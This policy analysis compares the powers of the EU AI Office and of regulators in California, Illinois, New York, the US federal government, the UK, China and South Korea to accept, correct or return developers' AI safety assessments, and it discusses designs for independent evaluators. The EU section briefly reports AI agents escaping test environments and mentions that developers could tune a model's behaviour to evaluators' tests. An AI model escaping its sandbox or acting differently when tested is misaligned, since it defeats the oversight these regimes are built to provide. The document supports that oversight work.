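The AI Office does not have to approve a Model Report. The code, the enforcement articles and the Commission's procedural rules contain no approval step. In the code, a "confirmed" report is one that has passed the developer's own approval process.

Under these texts, silence from the Commission does not count as acceptance. A developer that hears nothing for six months cannot claim that the Commission has accepted its report, and the Commission can still ask questions or test the model. However, the Commission has only five years to impose a fine, starting when the conduct ends. Investigative steps can restart this period, up to a total of ten years.

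If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing them. This is the closest it comes to formally accepting an assessment, but the decision clears the developer's conduct and is not an endorsement of its safety findings. The Commission can reopen the case if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

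None of the provisions expressly lets the Commission order a developer to redo an evaluation. The power to require compliance in Article 93 would be the natural basis for such an order, but it refers only to Articles 53 and 54. The duty to evaluate models with systemic risk is in Article 55, along with the other duties specific to those models.

The Commission could try to get a new evaluation in other ways, but each has a weakness. It could request information that only a new test would provide, but Article 91 does not settle whether a developer must create information it does not have. It could treat a new test as a measure to reduce risk, but it would first have to evaluate the model itself and find serious cause for concern. It could also fine the developer for the faulty evaluation as a breach of Article 55, but a fine would not directly require a new one.

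A recital in the Act's preamble (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) supports a broader reading. It says that the Commission should be able to enforce developers' obligations by requesting appropriate measures, and it makes no exception for Article 55. But recitals only help interpret a law and cannot add a power that its articles leave out. A developer might still agree to a retest during a structured dialogue, knowing that the Commission could otherwise test the model itself.

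The Act also has no rule that replaces the developer's result with the Commission's. If the AI Office repeated the network attack at the full budget and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the Model Report would still contain the developer's result of 0 of 10 and its finding of low risk. The Commission could use its own result to request a lower budget for customers, but Article 92 does not require the developer to include that result in its report.

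A developer that had signed the code would probably have to revise the report anyway, because the new result would be evidence that its assessment was materially inaccurate. The developer would then be responsible for the new conclusion. This avoids the problem with the Australian tribunal rule, which would treat the regulator's finding as the developer's own. But if the developer disputed the result, the public might never learn of the disagreement, because the Commission does not have to publish its evaluation.

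### The rules for evaluations and proceedings

The Act left the details of evaluations and proceedings to a further regulation. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

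Under the regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a developer who could watch the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to suit them.

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft's provision for employee-level access. The association argued that the standard was inconsistent because employees' access differs between companies, and it asked for access to be limited to what was necessary and proportionate. It also objected that developers could not contest the terms before complying. The final version requires access to be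 appropriate to the evaluation's aims but still allows employee-level access, and it adds no procedure for contesting the terms in advance.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If the imagined developer was about to release its model, the Commission could use this power to prevent the release while someone repeated the test. But if the developer had reported honestly and thoroughly on a dangerous model, there might be no breach, and the Commission would have to use its Article 93 power to restrict the model instead.

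Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. The developer can use it to challenge the settings or scoring of a test that the Commission relies on, but has this opportunity only when the Commission is considering a fine.

The regulation also treats a file as not received if the Commission cannot use it, for example because it is damaged or contains malware. The sender then gets a chance to fix the problem. Unlike the completeness check for EU chemical files, this rule doesn't cover missing content, so a readable report that omits the token budget would still count as received.

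### The dispute over independent experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the access and emergency powers but thought the draft's independence rules were too weak. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) objected that the rules concentrated on ownership, management and contracts, and missed other ties, such as research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards. Uuk also objected that the Commission only had to take ties into account, and that experts did not have to declare their interests.

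Uuk compared the draft with the rules at two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority makes experts declare a wide range of interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

Uuk wanted the rules to become stricter over time, because few people can evaluate advanced models and many of them work for developers. The institute proposed ignoring experts' past ties to developers until August 2028, as long as they had no current ones. After that, a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert.

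The final regulation met some of these objections:

| Subject | March draft | Institute's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past contracts | With the developer under evaluation, over 12 months | A ban on recent conflicts involving any developer, from August 2028 | With any developer, over at least 12 months, as a factor to consider |
| Declaration of interests | Not required | Required, public and covering three years | Required, with no express duty to publish |
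| Loss of independence | No rule for ending the appointment | Commission must end the appointment | Commission may end the appointment |
| Later work for developers | No restriction | Banned for 12 months | No restriction |

The Commission has more information about conflicts of interest than it would have had under the draft, but it can choose what to do about them. An expert could still evaluate a developer's model and join the company a month later. Uuk warned that the prospect of such a job could encourage favourable assessments.

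The institute also asked for longer evaluations of models with systemic risk, published summaries of the results, and explicit access to versions without safeguards, but the final text includes none of these. The Commission can probably still demand a version without safeguards, because the developer must provide every element of the model needed for the evaluation. An explicit rule would have prevented disputes over this access when an evaluation is urgent.

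### The first months of enforcement

When its powers took effect, the AI Office had already appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, and the panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The powers do not yet apply to every model, because those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land.

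A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday, though the AI Office may have sent requests on more than one day. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but developers had to answer them under Article 91.

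Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

On 6 November, after the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later discussed the inquiry with journalists in Lisbon, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that the developers had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was still analysing their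 replies.

Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows that its model was involved. That deadline helps little if the developer has not noticed what its agents are doing, which Virkkunen said sometimes happens. Asked what might follow, she told ECO that the Commission always starts by requesting information but can also open investigations.

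## Powers in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The European Commission can demand information from a developer and test its model. American state laws give regulators less power. They require developers to describe their safety work and punish false statements, but do little to regulate the assessments themselves. The UK has a public institute that is skilled at testing models but has no legal powers. South Korea's science minister can order a company to correct a violation of the law. China comes closest to having regulators accept or return assessments, although its officials are mainly concerned with what a chatbot writes, not with whether a model could break into a network.

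### California's risk summaries

Most duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

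The only assessments a developer has to send to the state concern risks from internal use of its own models. It sends a summary of these to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The Office must review reports of serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to review the risk summaries or set a procedure for handling one it finds unconvincing. Only staff who need the summaries may see them, and the state's public records law does not cover them, so outsiders can't check them.

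Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its model in California. The model had failed a simulated network attack ten times, but in tests that used only a tenth of the computing budget customers get. The developer would publish a summary of its assessment on its own website. No provision expressly requires it to state the token budget, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures.

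The law might not cover this danger. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An attack in which a criminal directs the model's every step would probably not count.

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can sue, for example, over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a finding of low risk that omits the token budget might count as misleading. But the developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

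The Attorney General can also sue a developer that breaks its own framework. If the developer promised in the framework to test at the budget customers will have, the case would be easy to prove. If the framework did not mention budgets, there would be no breach, so a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less.

The Attorney General would first have to learn about the fault. The state's best source might be an engineer who knew about the small budget. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation if they assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.

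*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence that legislators can use to make later policy. For that purpose, it matters less that nobody rules on each summary. But the law doesn't let the Office demand the logs behind a summary or run its own test, so the Office may have trouble telling strong evidence from weak.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate the people who check AI systems. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misrepresentation in an audit report.

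Developers don't have to hire these evaluators. Each evaluator will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to submit its findings about particular models. The state therefore decides whether an evaluator is fit to assess models but doesn't rule on its assessments.

According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify models and decertify those that fell short. If a certified model then injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A private body's acceptance of a developer's safety claims could thus have had legal effect. Under the law as passed, a court may treat an audit performed to an identified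 standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive proof.

Late amendments to the bill, dated 24 August, removed another public body, a proposed state commission, along with the provisions for state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed these changes but still considered a framework specific to California premature.

The companion law covers a broader group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only auditors on a state registry may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the audited company. The agency can investigate an auditor that breaks the rules, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but none of these steps would change a faulty report.

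An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped the extension.

California may add to these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

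### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to make developers pay for an outside check. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, so developers will regularly send Illinois's emergency management agency summaries of risks from internal use.

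Developers will have much less time to report incidents in Illinois than in California. California allows 15 days for most serious incidents. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must cover:

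- whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and any material deviations
- the quality of its internal controls
- recommended improvements
- the auditor's own methods and its procedures for handling conflicts of interest

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as covering catastrophic risk assessments. Wilson Sonsini's more detailed account suggests that the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. A developer could pass this check even if its framework was weak and its conclusion about a model was wrong.

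In the imagined case, an auditor who saw the full test records would have a good chance of noticing the small token budget. The auditor could call this a deviation if the developer had promised realistic tests in its framework. Otherwise, it could recommend a better test. But the audit is annual, so customers might already have had the model for months by then.

The developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days and send it to the agency and the Attorney General, according to *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Both offices would then have an outsider's view of the developer's work, which California's Office of Emergency Services does not receive. Their next step would probably be a lawsuit rather than an order to redo the test. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney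 General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Kalkar and colleagues report that three other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which up to five verification organisations will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Virginia has asked a commission to study whether such organisations would be useful, and an Ohio bill would offer them a voluntary licence.

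### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She had agreed amendments with the legislature and signed them in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way.

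The main difference in New York is that the information will go to an office being created inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees towards its costs, according to BillTrack50. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make rules and enforce the law as broad. The department might, for instance, require every test summary to state the token budget. Treating a summary without one as a breach would then be close to refusing an incomplete file. A rule requiring approval before a release would be much harder to defend in court, because the Act is built around disclosure and contains no approval step.

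New York will also have more technical help than most states if its planned centre at Binghamton University works as intended. The office could then compare developers' claims with the centre's own results.

In December 2026, SB 53 is therefore the only one of the three states' main safety laws in force. Federal law could also limit all of them, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could replace the states' rules with national ones.

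### Federal testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the federal government under voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

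Under such an agreement, a developer gives CAISI a model to test and does not submit an assessment for approval. Even if CAISI ran the imagined network attack at the full budget and the model succeeded, CAISI could not make the developer withdraw its finding of low risk or delay the release. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and Hatheway doubts that it is independent enough to be an effective check.

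The same week, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on early access to new models. The order would have set up a working group of officials and industry executives to develop options for vetting models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence would have overseen the reviews. A review would not necessarily have led the government to block a model, and Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

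Two months later, developers still decided how much access to give. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes developers granting access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The paper also discusses a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July. The proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.

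Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models to a new body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the US. The body could make a developer repeat a faulty evaluation only after that change, when it could hold back the model until the evaluation was redone. Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis's article that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same approach.

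The US government chose a looser arrangement in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court, and gives no federal agency the authority to rule on an assessment.

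### The bills before Congress

Two proposals would give federal law a larger role, and both rely on private verification organisations. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have CAISI license most of the organisations that assess advanced models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Assessors licensed through the Department of Commerce would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks.

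Neither is law. The FRONTIER AI Act has the support of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also worked on the discussion draft, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called in September for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

An assessment every six months would be twice as frequent as the Illinois audit and would address the risks more directly. It might still come too late for some models, because a model released a week after one assessment would not be assessed for more than five months unless the law also required a review of each major release.

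Licensing would also give the government power over the assessor rather than over the assessment. Commerce could revoke the licence of an organisation that accepted the ten failed attacks without asking about the token budget. That would discourage others from being careless, but the finding of low risk would stand until someone reviewed it again. The department or the organisation would need a separate power to return the assessment.

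### The UK's institute without powers

The UK government has one of the strongest teams of AI testers in the world, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator". The institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety.

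That last gap matters most for a disputed assessment. Suppose the institute ran the imagined test at the full budget and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute could tell the developer and, if their agreement allowed, the public, but the developer could disagree and release the model the same day.

The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. Three of them bear directly on assessments:

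- Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before a release.
- Public authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's use.

Closing only one of these gaps would achieve little. If developers had to provide evidence that officials could not verify, officials would still have to take it largely on trust. A developer could also ignore an order to redo an assessment if the regulator had no power to halt a release. The committee also finds that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so even a well-equipped regulator would have no agreed standard for accepting an assessment.

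The committee thinks that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. On that view, the institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers or a regulator acting under a law would decide. This would protect the institute's working relationship with developers, who might share less if its testers could also punish them. However, the officials making the decision would have less direct knowledge of the evidence.

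A new UK law would also have limited reach, because most of the leading models come from companies based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could restrict a service sold to British customers, but it could do little once a foreign developer had published a model's weights. The committee treats such irreversible releases as a separate gap. It has asked for evidence on an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

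The recommendations do not bind the government. By convention it replies to a select committee within two months, which would be mid-January 2027.

### China's filing procedure

China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal use that concerns California.

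The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under a 2024 technical document that became the basis for a national standard, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions it should answer.

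The last requirement catches providers that make a model look safe by having it refuse nearly everything. The thresholds also give officials something definite to check, which none of the American state laws does. But a high score shows little about the dangers that concern Western regulators most. A model could answer every question acceptably and still be able to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, because the test doesn't include such tasks.

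The provider files its report and supporting material, including the test questions and the list of blocked keywords, with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The national administration then reviews the application. A company that builds its service on someone else's filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

Chinese officials retest models. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that local officials put long lists of questions to companies' models and looked at their training data. Questioning a model is far easier than repeating a simulated cyberattack, since an official needs only an account and a set of questions.

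They also send applications back. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The staff asked other companies what might be wrong, made changes and passed on the second attempt, after several months. This is one anonymous account from 2024, and practice may have changed since, but it is a clear example of a return order without usable reasons.

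China's related rules on recommendation algorithms are more explicit. Within 30 working days, officials must either register a complete filing and issue a number, or refuse an incomplete one and give reasons. The duty to give reasons covers missing documents but doesn't require officials to explain why they object to a model's answers.

When officials register a service, they in effect accept its assessment, at least for the purpose of launch. They don't normally write their own results into the provider's report, so the procedure has no close equivalent to correction. After launch, they can still inspect the service, demand explanations of its training data and algorithms, and order the provider to fix violations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

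### South Korea's correction orders

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets special duties for developers of very large AI systems. Its implementing decree puts the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California, and adds further criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

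The Act doesn't require the minister to approve the results, and a developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing a model. If the ministry finds signs of a breach or receives a complaint, it can demand documents and send officials to investigate. If it confirms the breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

"Correct" here means that the company must change its own conduct. The minister does not replace findings in the developer's report, so an order about a faulty assessment would work more like returning the assessment than correcting it.

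Whether the minister could use this power in the imagined case depends on what the law means by assessing a risk. The ministry could argue that the developer did not assess the risk customers create, because it made only ten attempts at a tenth of the customers' budget. The developer would reply that it did assess the risk, and that the Act does not prescribe a budget. The ministry would have a stronger case if its detailed rules or guidance already called for tests under realistic conditions.

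A company that disobeys even a well-founded order faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry said before the Act took effect that it would not impose fines for at least a year. A retest of 30 attempts at the full budget would use 3 billion tokens and cost $30,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, which is more than the maximum fine. A large company might still comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

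### The powers side by side

The table shows each authority's powers as of December 2026. "No" means the authority has no express power to make that decision about a developer's assessment.

| Jurisdiction | What the developer provides | Who receives or reviews it | Accept | Correct | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, with no duty to review them | No | No | No |
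| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar summaries, and an audit summary from 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a private auditor checks compliance | No | No; the auditor recommends improvements | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Disclosure statements and incident reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No | No, though its rules could set minimum contents |
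| US federal government | Access to models, by agreement | CAISI | No | No; it has only its own test results | No |
| United Kingdom | Access to models, by agreement | AI Security Institute | No | No; it has only its own test results | No |
| China | Security assessment and test material for a public service | Provincial and national cyberspace offices | Yes, by registering the service | No | Yes, in practice |
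| South Korea | Results of risk management for very large systems | Minister of Science and ICT | No | No | In part, through an order to correct a breach |

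## How to design the bodies that evaluate and review

Even a regulator with full legal powers over an assessment would depend on the people who produced the evidence. Developers choose most outside evaluators of AI models and pay many of them. How much this distorts AI evaluations is unknown, but a field experiment in India measured the effect of a similar arrangement on pollution audits.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

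In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

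Yet regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking the readings they reported.

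The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
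- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% were. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention.

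The reform reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reform group, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Honest reports exposed those plants to the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty.

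Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution under the reform than under the other system, so the improvement did not come simply from giving the work to more honest firms.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reform group got all four. The changes also reinforce one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Without random assignment of auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of measuring has a reason to invent the results, no matter who assigns the work. The researchers found evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence did not come from a randomized comparison.

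A second trial suggests that extra checking achieves little by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the researchers' funder, describes doubling government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and any penalty. An AI institute that tests models but has no power to act on the results could have the same problem.

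### How far the lesson applies to AI

AI evaluators can depend on a developer even if they take no money from it, because they need access to its models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A reform that only replaced the developer's payments with other funding would leave this pressure in place.

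The Gujarat reform also had advantages that an AI regulator might lack. Researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether a pool stays independent when the audited industry pays into it. The reform also improved only the audits that took place, and each year about 30% of the plants in the reform group submitted no audit.

The colleges could also measure the same chimney with the same method as the auditor. AI evaluators have no standard method, and even careful ones can disagree by chance. If a model completes a simulated attack 20% of the time and two evaluators each give it ten attempts, their counts of successful attacks will differ by three or more about 16% of the time. A bonus for agreement in a single case would therefore partly reward luck. It would make more sense to base the bonus on many evaluations, or on whether the evaluator followed the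 agreed plan.

The regulator would also have to repeat a larger share of AI evaluations. If it repeats a random fifth of reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding every check. An AI evaluator might produce only five reports a year, and one who falsified all five would have a 33% chance. Repeating half of the reports would cut that to 3%. These figures assume that a repeat test always exposes a false report, which is optimistic for AI.

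### Public testers, licensed firms and hired evaluators

A government can have its own staff test models, license and supervise private evaluators, or let developers hire any evaluator they like. Stein and colleagues separate an audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They looked for patterns in how nine industries divide these jobs between public and private bodies. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

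Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and a few companies dominated the market. Advanced AI has most of these features. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part in tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could handle many tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

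The 2024 paper estimating that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff describes that estimate as a first, simplistic one. It also acknowledges that the size of the AI industry may be a poor guide to the number of audits it needs. The comparison with aviation needs care too, because the FAA delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a public institute is well placed to write tests that draw on classified information, for example about engineered pathogens. But having an institute write tests is expensive and does little to build outside expertise. Developers can write tests more cheaply and know their models best, though they have a reason to favour tests their models will pass. An institute could instead hire outside experts and write the tests with them, which would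 also make the work easier to supervise.

A regulator can let private firms review applications and still make the final decision itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for some medical devices. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of some lower-risk devices have been able to send their applications to a firm the FDA has accredited instead of directly to the FDA. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. The firm reviews the application and recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision. If the FDA doesn't follow the recommendation, it must explain why to both the firm and the manufacturer.

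The FDA used to repeat so much of the firms' work that, in a 2017 agreement with industry, it set itself the goal of ending routine re-reviews. Private review is nearly pointless if the regulator repeats all of it, because the manufacturer pays for it and gains little time, but without any repeats the regulator would have to trust a firm that the manufacturer selected. Random checks like those used in Gujarat are a reasonable compromise, along with a full repeat of any test that could reveal a catastrophic risk.

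The choice of evaluator could decide whether anyone notices the small computing budget in the imagined assessment.

| Who runs the test | Why it might catch the small budget | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Public institute | It sets the budget itself and has no client to lose | It may lack staff or access to the model |
| Licensed firm, assigned by an outside body | Its next job does not depend on the developer | It may do only what its licence requires |
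| Firm hired by the developer | It can start quickly and may know the model well | Asking for a larger budget could cost it the next contract |

A public institute seems best for the few tests that could reveal a catastrophic danger, and assigned firms seem best for most of the rest. Developers would still hire evaluators for their own purposes, and a regulator could use those evaluators' results as a starting point.

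### Collecting the money and assigning the work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system close to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a pool. An administrator that neither developers nor evaluators govern would assign evaluators and pay them from the pool. Part of the pool would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

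The main difference from Gujarat is that evaluators would bid for the work. The administrator would first rule out bidders without the necessary skills or security, then compare prices. This suits AI better than a pure lottery, because a firm good at testing hacking may know nothing about biology. But whoever chooses among the bidders could develop favourites, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest published rules and some rotation. A developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

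Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they find. They reject extra pay for finding more failures, since that would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would let developers pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". They also want every multi-year funding agreement to include access to models, including those used only inside the company, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either funding or access while continuing to provide the other.

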